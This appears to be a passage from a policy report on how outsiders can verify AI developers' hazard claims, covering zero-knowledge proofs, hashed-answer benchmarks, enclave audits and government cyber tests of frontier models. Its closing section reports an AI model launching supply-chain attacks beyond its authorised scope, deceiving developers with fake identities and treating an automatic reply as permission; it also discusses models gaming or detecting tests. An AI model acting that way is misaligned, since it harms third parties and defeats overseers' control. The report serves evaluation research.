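1. It computes a hash of the circuit and publishes it.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every test input and checks the answers.
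4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if either exceeds a stated limit.

Google ran this program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, while keeping the private input hidden. Anyone can check the proof without contacting Google.

The limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. Each addition also needs about 200,000 gates for table lookups, so the first circuit needs about 2.9 million gates per addition. For 28 additions, that comes to about 81 million gates, which is within the headline claim of 90 million.

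Of the four parts of a hazard claim, this provides strong evidence for existence and decent evidence for reliability. It provides no evidence about when someone will build the machine. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the figure of half a million physical qubits assumes error rates that engineers have reached only on small systems. The company still advised its clients to design new systems to withstand quantum attacks, because preparing too late can't be undone, while the only risk of starting early is wasting some money.

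### What 9,024 tests can show

The checking program samples the circuit's behaviour, so a faulty circuit could get lucky. If a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e* of inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests is (1 − *e*)^9024:

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 2¹³⁰ |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

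The tests are therefore overwhelming evidence against an error rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Google claimed only that its circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, which is probably good enough for an attacker. Even if 1% errors simply added up over 28 additions, the attack would fail 28% of the time, and the attacker could run it again. Symbolic Software fairly complained that Google had not explained how the errors combine. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) lists several known techniques for bounding their effect, such as adding random offsets so that no input always fails.

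A subtler problem is that the prover can influence which tests are run. Ben's game works because he decides in secret whether to swap. A published proof has nobody to make that secret choice, so Google derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, using a standard method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover can't pick the tests for a given circuit, but can change the circuit. Adding two operations that cancel each other out leaves its behaviour the same and produces an entirely new set of 9,024 tests. A prover can repeat this in private and publish only the attempt that passes.

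People have done this in an open contest that copied Google's test. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how contestants improved point-addition circuits, often with the help of AI agents. Each entry contains a 48-bit number that changes only the tests. Of 400 accepted changes, 19 consisted mainly of a search for a lucky number, and about half of the changes that the organisers audited combined a new number with a real improvement.

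The contest's best-scoring circuit in late July passed all its tests, although it got about 0.19% of 100,000 independent inputs wrong. At that rate, a fresh set of 9,024 tests should produce about 17 failures, and a single attempt has about a 1 in 34 million chance of passing. This is why Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, call a pass "finite-sample evidence, not an all-input proof". They fixed some of the known failures in a later circuit and detected no failures when they tested it on another 100,000 fresh inputs.

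A prover who retried with all 2⁴⁸ numbers (about 280 trillion) could hide an error rate of roughly 0.37%, but hiding 1% would take around 2¹³⁰ attempts, which is infeasible. Google's claim of 99% therefore holds even if Google retried, and there is no evidence that it did.

A regulator could remove the problem with little extra work. The developer would first commit to the circuit by sending its hash. The regulator would then reply with a random number of its own, which the checking program would use to generate the tests. The developer would have only one attempt, as Anna does.

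### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's checking program to produce a proof of a better circuit. The circuit used 1,164 qubits, fewer than either of Google's, and apparently needed no Toffoli gates. Google's verification code accepted the proof, but Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had made no discovery in quantum computing.

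One bug was in the gate counter. To save computing time, Google's program skipped a check that each instruction in the secret circuit was one of the 18 it recognised. Trail of Bits supplied instructions with invalid codes that made the program perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates.

The other bug let a circuit simply erase a qubit, which shouldn't be possible because quantum operations have to be reversible. The program didn't check that an operation's two inputs and its output were different qubits, and an operation that used the same qubit for all three reset it to zero. This let Trail of Bits build the circuit out of ordinary logic. The design still took hard work, because the first complete version needed 1,288 qubits, too many to beat Google's smaller circuit.

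A claim of zero gates would make any expert suspicious. But Trail of Bits could have claimed any number, including a believable one, and nobody could have distinguished that proof from an honest one. Google has since repaired the program, and Trail of Bits says the bugs do not affect Google's scientific claims.

The tiny error probabilities in zero-knowledge proofs are misleading on their own, because a false claim can pass through a bug as well as through bad luck. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a dishonest prover has found a usable bug, the likelihood ratio can't be much more than a thousand, however small the proof's stated error probability. A ratio of a thousand is still excellent, but to justify that figure the verifier has to get people to attack the checking program before relying on it.

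The zkVM can have bugs of its own. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs that people already use to secure large sums of money. The maintainers have confirmed and fixed all of them. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, so a big enough quantum computer could forge it.

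Trail of Bits concluded that these systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. That can be worthwhile, since outsiders can inspect a public checking program but not a secret circuit. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published the program with good documentation.

### Two months of secrecy

The secret lasted about two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) describes circuits that use slightly more qubits and slightly fewer gates than Google's, and Schrottenloher also published the code to build and test them. On 1 June Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the more efficient method, congratulated Schrottenloher, a French researcher, on matching it.

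| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Can outsiders inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |

Schrottenloher's work is better evidence than the proof for most purposes, because it lets everyone see that circuits of this size exist. It can't show that Google had its circuits in March, but that hardly matters now. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) argues that security planners can now use the numbers with confidence.

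Gidney (2026) explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had never expected the secret to last the year. Four months before the announcement, it had published a technique for more efficient quantum multiplication in a paper on another subject. Multiplication is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, and Schrottenloher connected the two. Gidney had accepted the proof as a compromise between publishing and keeping quiet, and had liked the idea of trying one. He now thinks that researchers should "just publish openly".

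His first point is that a secret attracts attention. Very few people work on quantum computing, and the announcement could easily have multiplied the number working on this problem. He cites the contest as a direct consequence of Google's paper. By late July it had more than a hundred participants, and the product of qubits and gates for their best circuit was less than half that of Google's. The comparison is loose because the contest task was somewhat easier. The contestants also borrowed from Schrottenloher's open design, so their progress wasn't due entirely to secrecy.

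His second reason is that knowing a solution exists can remove most of the difficulty of finding it, since nobody has to worry about wasting years on something impossible. His third is that criminals and hostile governments learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the secret.

The first two objections are to announcing a discovery while withholding it. They would also have applied if Google had published its numbers with no proof, and they apply to a developer who announces that its model can find flaws in every major browser. Google could have avoided both problems by saying nothing, but then the people who need to replace the cryptography would have been planning with the wrong numbers. Coercion is the only one of the three problems that a proof clearly makes worse, because the proof removes any doubt that the target has the secret.

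Gidney's conclusion is convincing for quantum circuits. Replacing the world's cryptography takes years, so two months of secrecy helped defenders very little, and no attacker yet has a machine that could run the circuits. His argument is weaker for ordinary software, because a maintainer can often fix a flaw in two months and an attacker could use an exploit the day it's published. A proof that keeps the details secret for only a few weeks may then be very useful. Trail of Bits adds that such a proof can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also need the technical details.

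### Proofs of software exploits

The same method can show that a program has a flaw. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that turns a public program and a type of flaw into a formal statement. The prover then shows that she knows an input that makes the program break a safety rule within a certain number of steps. The verifier learns that the program has a flaw of this type, but not where it is or how to trigger it.

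They tested the tool on known flaws in old versions of three pieces of software. Two were memory errors in the graphics libraries GRIT and FFmpeg, and the third was Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that leaked private data.

A memory error is fairly easy to define, because the program reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't, but a leak is harder to define. Ordinary security tools flag any code that might leak private data, and programmers tolerate the false alarms. A false alarm would make a proof worthless, so Cuéllar and colleagues wrote a stricter rule that triggers only when private data definitely affects public output. As a result, the rule may miss some real leaks.

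The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because a proof has to account for every step the program takes, and real programs take a great many. Much of *Cheesecloth* covers how to shrink the statement without giving away hints, and in some cases the researchers still had to divide up the program by hand. Before the Google affair, Trail of Bits had also worked on proofs of exploits for the MSP430, a small processor used in embedded devices.

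Blockchains suit these proofs better because their rules already exist as a precise public program. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), someone could prove that a series of transactions would drain an account, without revealing the transactions. The proof would guarantee that the same series works on the real network from the same starting state.

A regulator should also ask whether it can pass the proof on. *Cheesecloth* used a protocol in which the prover and verifier exchange several rounds of messages. The exchange can convince the verifier who takes part, but a record of it may not convince a judge, because the verifier could have made it up, just as Ben could have made up his notes. Google's proof avoids this problem because anyone can check it. *Cheesecloth* produces its statements in standard formats, so a prover could use them with a different protocol.

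Even a valid exploit proof can be misleading if the statement it proves is badly chosen. Anthropic could in theory have attached a valid proof to each of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, but because the test left out the browser's sandbox, none would have shown that an attacker could take over an ordinary user's computer. The proofs also would not have shown that the model wrote the exploits, which would require the developer to prove something about the model itself.

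### Proofs of a model's test scores

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for a developer to prove a model's test score while keeping its weights secret. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a hash of them, runs the model on a set of test questions and proves that those weights produced the answers behind the reported score. A verifier can later check that a customer is getting answers from the same model.

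Generating these proofs takes so much computation that early demonstrations used small models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) cut the time to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters to under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a test of a thousand questions would take more than ten days on one machine, and the leading models are probably much larger. Trusted hardware can do a similar job with far less computation, provided that the verifier trusts the manufacturer.

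Proofs that took less computation still wouldn't solve the problem of elicitation. A developer that wants its model to look harmless can give it a poor prompt, no tools and little time, then produce a valid proof that it scored badly. It can also run twenty tests and prove only the three results it likes. Model reports already have these gaps, and cryptography doesn't close them unless the verifier sets the tests, prompts and tools in advance. Proofs of test scores would be useful mainly for stopping a developer from inventing a score or secretly testing a different model, and there is little sign that either is the main problem today.

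### Claims that no program can check

The statement "this input crashes this program" suits a zero-knowledge proof because a crash can be defined precisely and a computer can check for one by running the program. Nobody can write a public test C that takes advice as input and correctly determines whether it would help a novice make a weapon, because that depends on what the novice already knows, what else is available online, whether the advice works in a laboratory and how often people make mistakes when they follow it.

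More powerful proof systems won't change this. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a secret program obeys a public rule about its behaviour over time, which covers far more than a single run. But someone still has to state the rule in formal logic, and there is no formula for "helpful to a novice".

A developer could try a substitute, such as a public grading program that rates how dangerous an answer is, and prove that its model produced an answer rated nine out of ten. But the proof would establish only the rating. The verifier would still have to determine whether the grader can recognise a protocol that works, which is as hard as the original question. A public grader would also let the developer search for harmless text that happens to score highly.

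A more modest use in biology would be to prove that the averages reported from Anthropic's virus trial follow from a sealed set of mark sheets, without revealing the protocols that participants wrote. People would still have to judge whether the graders marked fairly and whether results from biologists with doctorates tell us much about novices.

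## Tests run inside protected hardware

Cryptographic proofs of test scores are impractical for large models, and they still let the developer choose the test. An outsider could supply the test instead, but the developer won't hand over the weights for fear that someone will copy them. The tester may not want to hand over its questions either, because some could help an attacker and the developer might train its next model on them. Neither side has much reason to trust a computer that the other controls.

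As a compromise, the tester usually sends its questions to the developer's servers, as a customer would, and the developer promises not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that even an honest developer may accidentally include the questions in later training data. They know of no outsider who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret.

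### Questions with hashed answers

Testers can protect part of a test without any special hardware. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing the questions in full but the answers only as hashes. The answer key to an ordinary public test on biological weapons would itself be a handbook. With a hashmark, a developer can run its model on the questions, hash each answer and count how many hashes match the published ones.

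To make a benchmark with hashed answers, several experts write questions and hash their answers. They then answer each other's questions and hash those answers too. An auditor, who sees only the hashes and never the answers, keeps the questions that enough experts answered and for which the hashes match.

Hashes match only when the texts are identical, so each question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. This rules out questions whose answer is a long laboratory protocol.

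Guessing is a bigger weakness, as it is for any hash of a predictable text. Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash, which takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. That only helps if there are many plausible answers:

| Plausible answers | Time to try them all on one core |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 100,000 | 69 days |

An attacker with a hundred cores would get through the longest of these lists in 17 hours. A language model speeds this up by suggesting the most likely answers first. If a model usually gets a question wrong but finds the right answer somewhere in a hundred tries, its user can use the hashmark to identify the correct try in under two hours, which they could not do with the model alone. Bricman considered revealing only the total number of correct answers, but an attacker could then work out which answers are correct by changing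 one at a time and watching the total.

Bricman also acknowledges that a hashmark can't detect when a model withholds answers it is able to give. And if only the developer can run the model, the verifier has to take the developer's word for the score.

### How an enclave works

Protected hardware can provide evidence that the score is genuine. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its contents. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who read the memory directly would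 find only scrambled data.

The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program, and signs the hashes. This signed statement is called an attestation. The verifier supplies a random number for the chip to include, so that no one can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

A hash shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does. The solution is to publish source code that produces the same hash whenever anyone rebuilds it. Both sides can then read the program and confirm that the enclave is running it before they send in their secrets. They also have to check that the program gives outsiders no way in. If it allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed the hash.

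### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete testing procedure around these features:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A new enclave starts from publicly available software, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation covering both.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends in the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
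4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave produces one overall score and signs a statement tying it to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

Users can later check that they are getting the model the auditor tested. The developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident to show that an auditor had tested the model that was driving.

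They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The model was also public, and none of the benchmarks measured a dangerous ability, so the prototype tested only whether the procedure works and how much it costs.

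The enclave was slow, producing 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics chip, but their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, differ by a factor of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the cost of ordinary processors without an enclave. Switching from a graphics chip to ordinary processors therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave roughly doubled that.

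Newer graphics chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using them at less than 5%, though that figure comes from Nvidia.

Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. It scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, against 58.9% for an uncompressed version on the graphics chip, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. In a hazard test, a compressed model may look safer than the real one. An enclave can do the compression itself and attest that the smaller model came from the larger one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable.

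The design assumes that attackers may intercept network traffic or take snapshots of the machine's memory, but that the hardware's maker is trustworthy. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might still be able to extract a model by querying it.

### The pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, organised a small pilot in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The pilot used OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers run code on data they can't see. A researcher writes the test using mock versions of the model and questions, and the owners of the real model and questions both review the code before it runs on them. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running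 the test took just over a minute of that time.

Both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot therefore didn't achieve its main goal of protecting two organisations' actual confidential material.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported that two outside organisations, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, had run such tests on a Google DeepMind model. AVERI is a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage to promote external audits (Fortune, 2026).

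| | 2024 pilot | AVERI, 2026 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unused prompts from the AILuminate benchmark | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google | Google |
| Who saw the answers | The researcher who proposed the test | AVERI | The Singapore institute |

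In the 2026 tests, Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the weights. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff assess them. The technical report gives no scores, so it is evidence that the arrangement can work but not of how safe Gemini is.

The protection was also weaker than the full design requires. Ideally, each side reads all of the other's code. If part of it is a trade secret, the enclave can guarantee that the hidden part uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google's model relied on proprietary software that would have taken too much work to replace, so some of Google's code met neither condition. AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system's hash by rebuilding it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

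Google owned the model, provided the computer and vouched for what the computer was running. That arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but not for a regulator who suspects the developer of hiding something. An obvious improvement is to rent the machine from a third party. The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation.

AILuminate isn't a good test of most hazard claims either. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a measure of how well an AI system resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous or illegal behaviour, so it tests a model's safeguards more than its abilities. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, cautions that a good result only means "we have not identified critical safety weaknesses". Testing a hazard claim would require the developer to load a version of the model with its safeguards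 off and the tester to supply harder questions, but the same enclave could run both.

A larger model would be harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such chips, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried their method on more than one. Using more chips may be feasible, because Google describes an existing commercial service, Private AI Compute, in which many machines attest to each other and encrypt the traffic between them.

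Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Standards could reduce that work. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces of a computation, and attacks that interrupt the processor at chosen moments. They also cite a 2025 attack based on memory aliasing, in which two addresses refer to the same memory. Their list ends in 2025, so a verifier has to check for newer attacks before relying on a particular chip.

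A successful attack could leak the weights or the questions, or let someone forge an attestation. Forgery is the more serious problem for a verifier, because someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign any score without running the test. The developer has the strongest motive to do this, and it may keep the machine in its own building.

Attestations include the chip's firmware version, so once the manufacturer fixes a flaw, verifiers can defend against it by rejecting attestations from older versions. This protects future tests but doesn't restore confidence in earlier scores or make leaked questions secret again. For physical attacks, the better defence is to keep the machine where the developer can't reach it. Google says the machines in Private AI Compute are hardened against the physical extraction of data, but this offers less assurance if Google is the developer being tested.

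Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which controls the signing system and keeps the lowest layers of software secret. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so a machine's operator can't alter them to target one victim. They concede that the whole system fails if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to break all of it, but someone trying to steal the questions or weights would only have to break one maker's hardware. Suppose there are three kinds of chip, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. There is a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are broken, but about a 14% chance that at least one is. Using several makers makes sense if the main worry is a forged score, but a single well-guarded machine is probably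 better if a leak would be catastrophic.

### Whether it is the right model

An attestation identifies a model only by its hash. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could load a weaker model, and the attestation would still be valid. To catch this, the verifier needs to compare the attested hash with the hash of the model the claim is about.

If the model is on sale, the last stage of Attestable Audits lets customers check automatically that they are using the audited model, but only if the developer serves them from enclaves. That is a lot to ask, but not unreasonable. Google Cloud says that its Intel and Nvidia hardware provides enclaves for Apple's private AI service. If the developer has withheld the model, there are no customers to run the check. A regulator would instead have to compare the audited model's hash with that of a copy used inside the company, preferably the one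 that produced the alarming results.

The attestation needs to cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model as well as the weights. A hash of the weights alone might not distinguish Fable 5 from Claude Mythos 5, for example, because the difference between them is in the safeguards. But even a trivial update changes the hash, so the developer would have to repeat the test or argue that the old result still applies.

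### What a sealed score leaves out

An attestation shows which test ran, but not whether that test measures danger. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Bad tests are a problem for every kind of evaluation, and an enclave at least rules out some kinds of cheating, but sealing a test can also make it worse.

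Attestable Audits releases a single score, which keeps any dangerous answers inside the enclave but hides the reasons for a low score. The prototype's score on the knowledge test, for example, rises from 51.4% to 57.4% when the answers that the marking program couldn't read are excluded. A tester could change the prompt or fix the program after seeing those answers, but might conclude from the score alone that the model knew less than it did.

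AVERI's staff avoided this problem by reading the answers themselves. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, reading the answers would give the tester any hazardous content the model produced. The enclave could instead release the number of refusals and unreadable answers along with the score. The tester could tell from these figures that something had gone wrong, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from them.

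Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test advanced models' hacking abilities. They reason that if a model tampered with its test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the run would stop. But the chip hashes the software as it loads, so it wouldn't detect later tampering unless something hashed the software again.

For many software exploits, the enclave could also grade the answer by running the exploit against a copy of the target and reporting only whether it worked. A biological protocol would still need an expert to read it.

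## Closed testing by governments and outside experts

Only an expert who reads a biological protocol can judge whether it would work. In closed testing, the developer lets an outside expert use the model, usually a version with its safeguards turned off, and read any dangerous answers it gives. The expert then publishes a finding, such as a success rate, and keeps the answers private. A few outsiders therefore see the hazardous content, which a zero-knowledge proof or a fully sealed enclave would prevent.

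In return, the verifier gets human judgement, which can reveal problems with an answer that would not show up if an enclave released only the score. For example, when SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a task about evading biosecurity screening, one answer earned full marks, which SecureBio had never seen before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that SecureBio's experts then reviewed the answer and found reasons to doubt that the plan would work efficiently or reliably.

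### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the 2024 enclave pilot under its earlier name, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

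The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

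The model took over the network in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 6.7% to 65.2%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the model would succeed three or more times in ten about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the top, the model would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely. An attacker would need an average of about fifteen attempts per success at the lower rate and fewer than two at the higher one.

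The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Better evidence of progress is that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

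These results confirm only part of Anthropic's claim. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's main claim was that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and a simulated office network can't test that.

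The security firm XBOW came closer to checking the developer's claim when ten of its experts tested the model on finding flaws. They called it "a major advance" and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code. It found flaws in the sandbox around the JavaScript engine of Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, where earlier models had produced only false alarms. XBOW also found that the model depended heavily on having a running system to experiment on, and rated it "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe. These results are good evidence of a large improvement, but they fall well short of confirming the claim about "every major operating system and browser".

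An outside tester can also compare rival companies' models on the same tasks, which helps with uplift. The Decoder later reported AISI's figures for expert-level challenges:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's own Opus 4.7 at these tasks, but within weeks another company had a model about as good, with the gap between the two within the margin of error. A verifier judging uplift has to consider when the developer made the claim, because the other tools available to an attacker keep improving.

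### What outsiders confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, is easier to check than Anthropic's because it refers to a written threshold. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

1. Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
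2. Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A "hardened" system has defences set up to resist attack. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI's own staff gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, without hints. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The staff then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. OpenAI says the attack escaped the browser's sandbox, a barrier that was missing from Anthropic's Firefox test. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because many copies may still have the flaws.

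Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

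Irregular therefore confirmed most of the alarming picture, but not the "hardened" condition on which OpenAI's threshold depends. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. OpenAI may also have put more effort into elicitation, since it gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which systems OpenAI attacked and how its staff had configured them.

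AISI provided better evidence for the second condition in December with a test called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave them only this goal and that they devised new techniques to reach it.

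Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports the number of runs. The calculation used for the April result gives these ranges for the others:

| Test | Model | Successes | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
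| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so it is hard to argue that AISI designed the test to produce an alarming result.

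AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though without login details. The models therefore began roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in, so the result doesn't show that they could carry out the whole attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation.

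The test also provides little evidence about consequences, because the company had automated defences but no security staff. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI did not measure uplift for human attackers. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that cost would not deter many attackers.

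### Attacks that nobody asked for

Outsiders can also test a developer's reassurances. OpenAI's system card described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

AISI got a different result in September, when it checked whether models would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. These were supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security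 reviews.

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can behave well on ordinary coding tasks and badly in a security test. A more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts, so the 29.2% reflects ability as well as willingness. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, and it warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even so, Astra did much worse than its predecessor on this test, when anyone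 relying on OpenAI's summary alone would have expected it to do better.

### When the government holds the secrets

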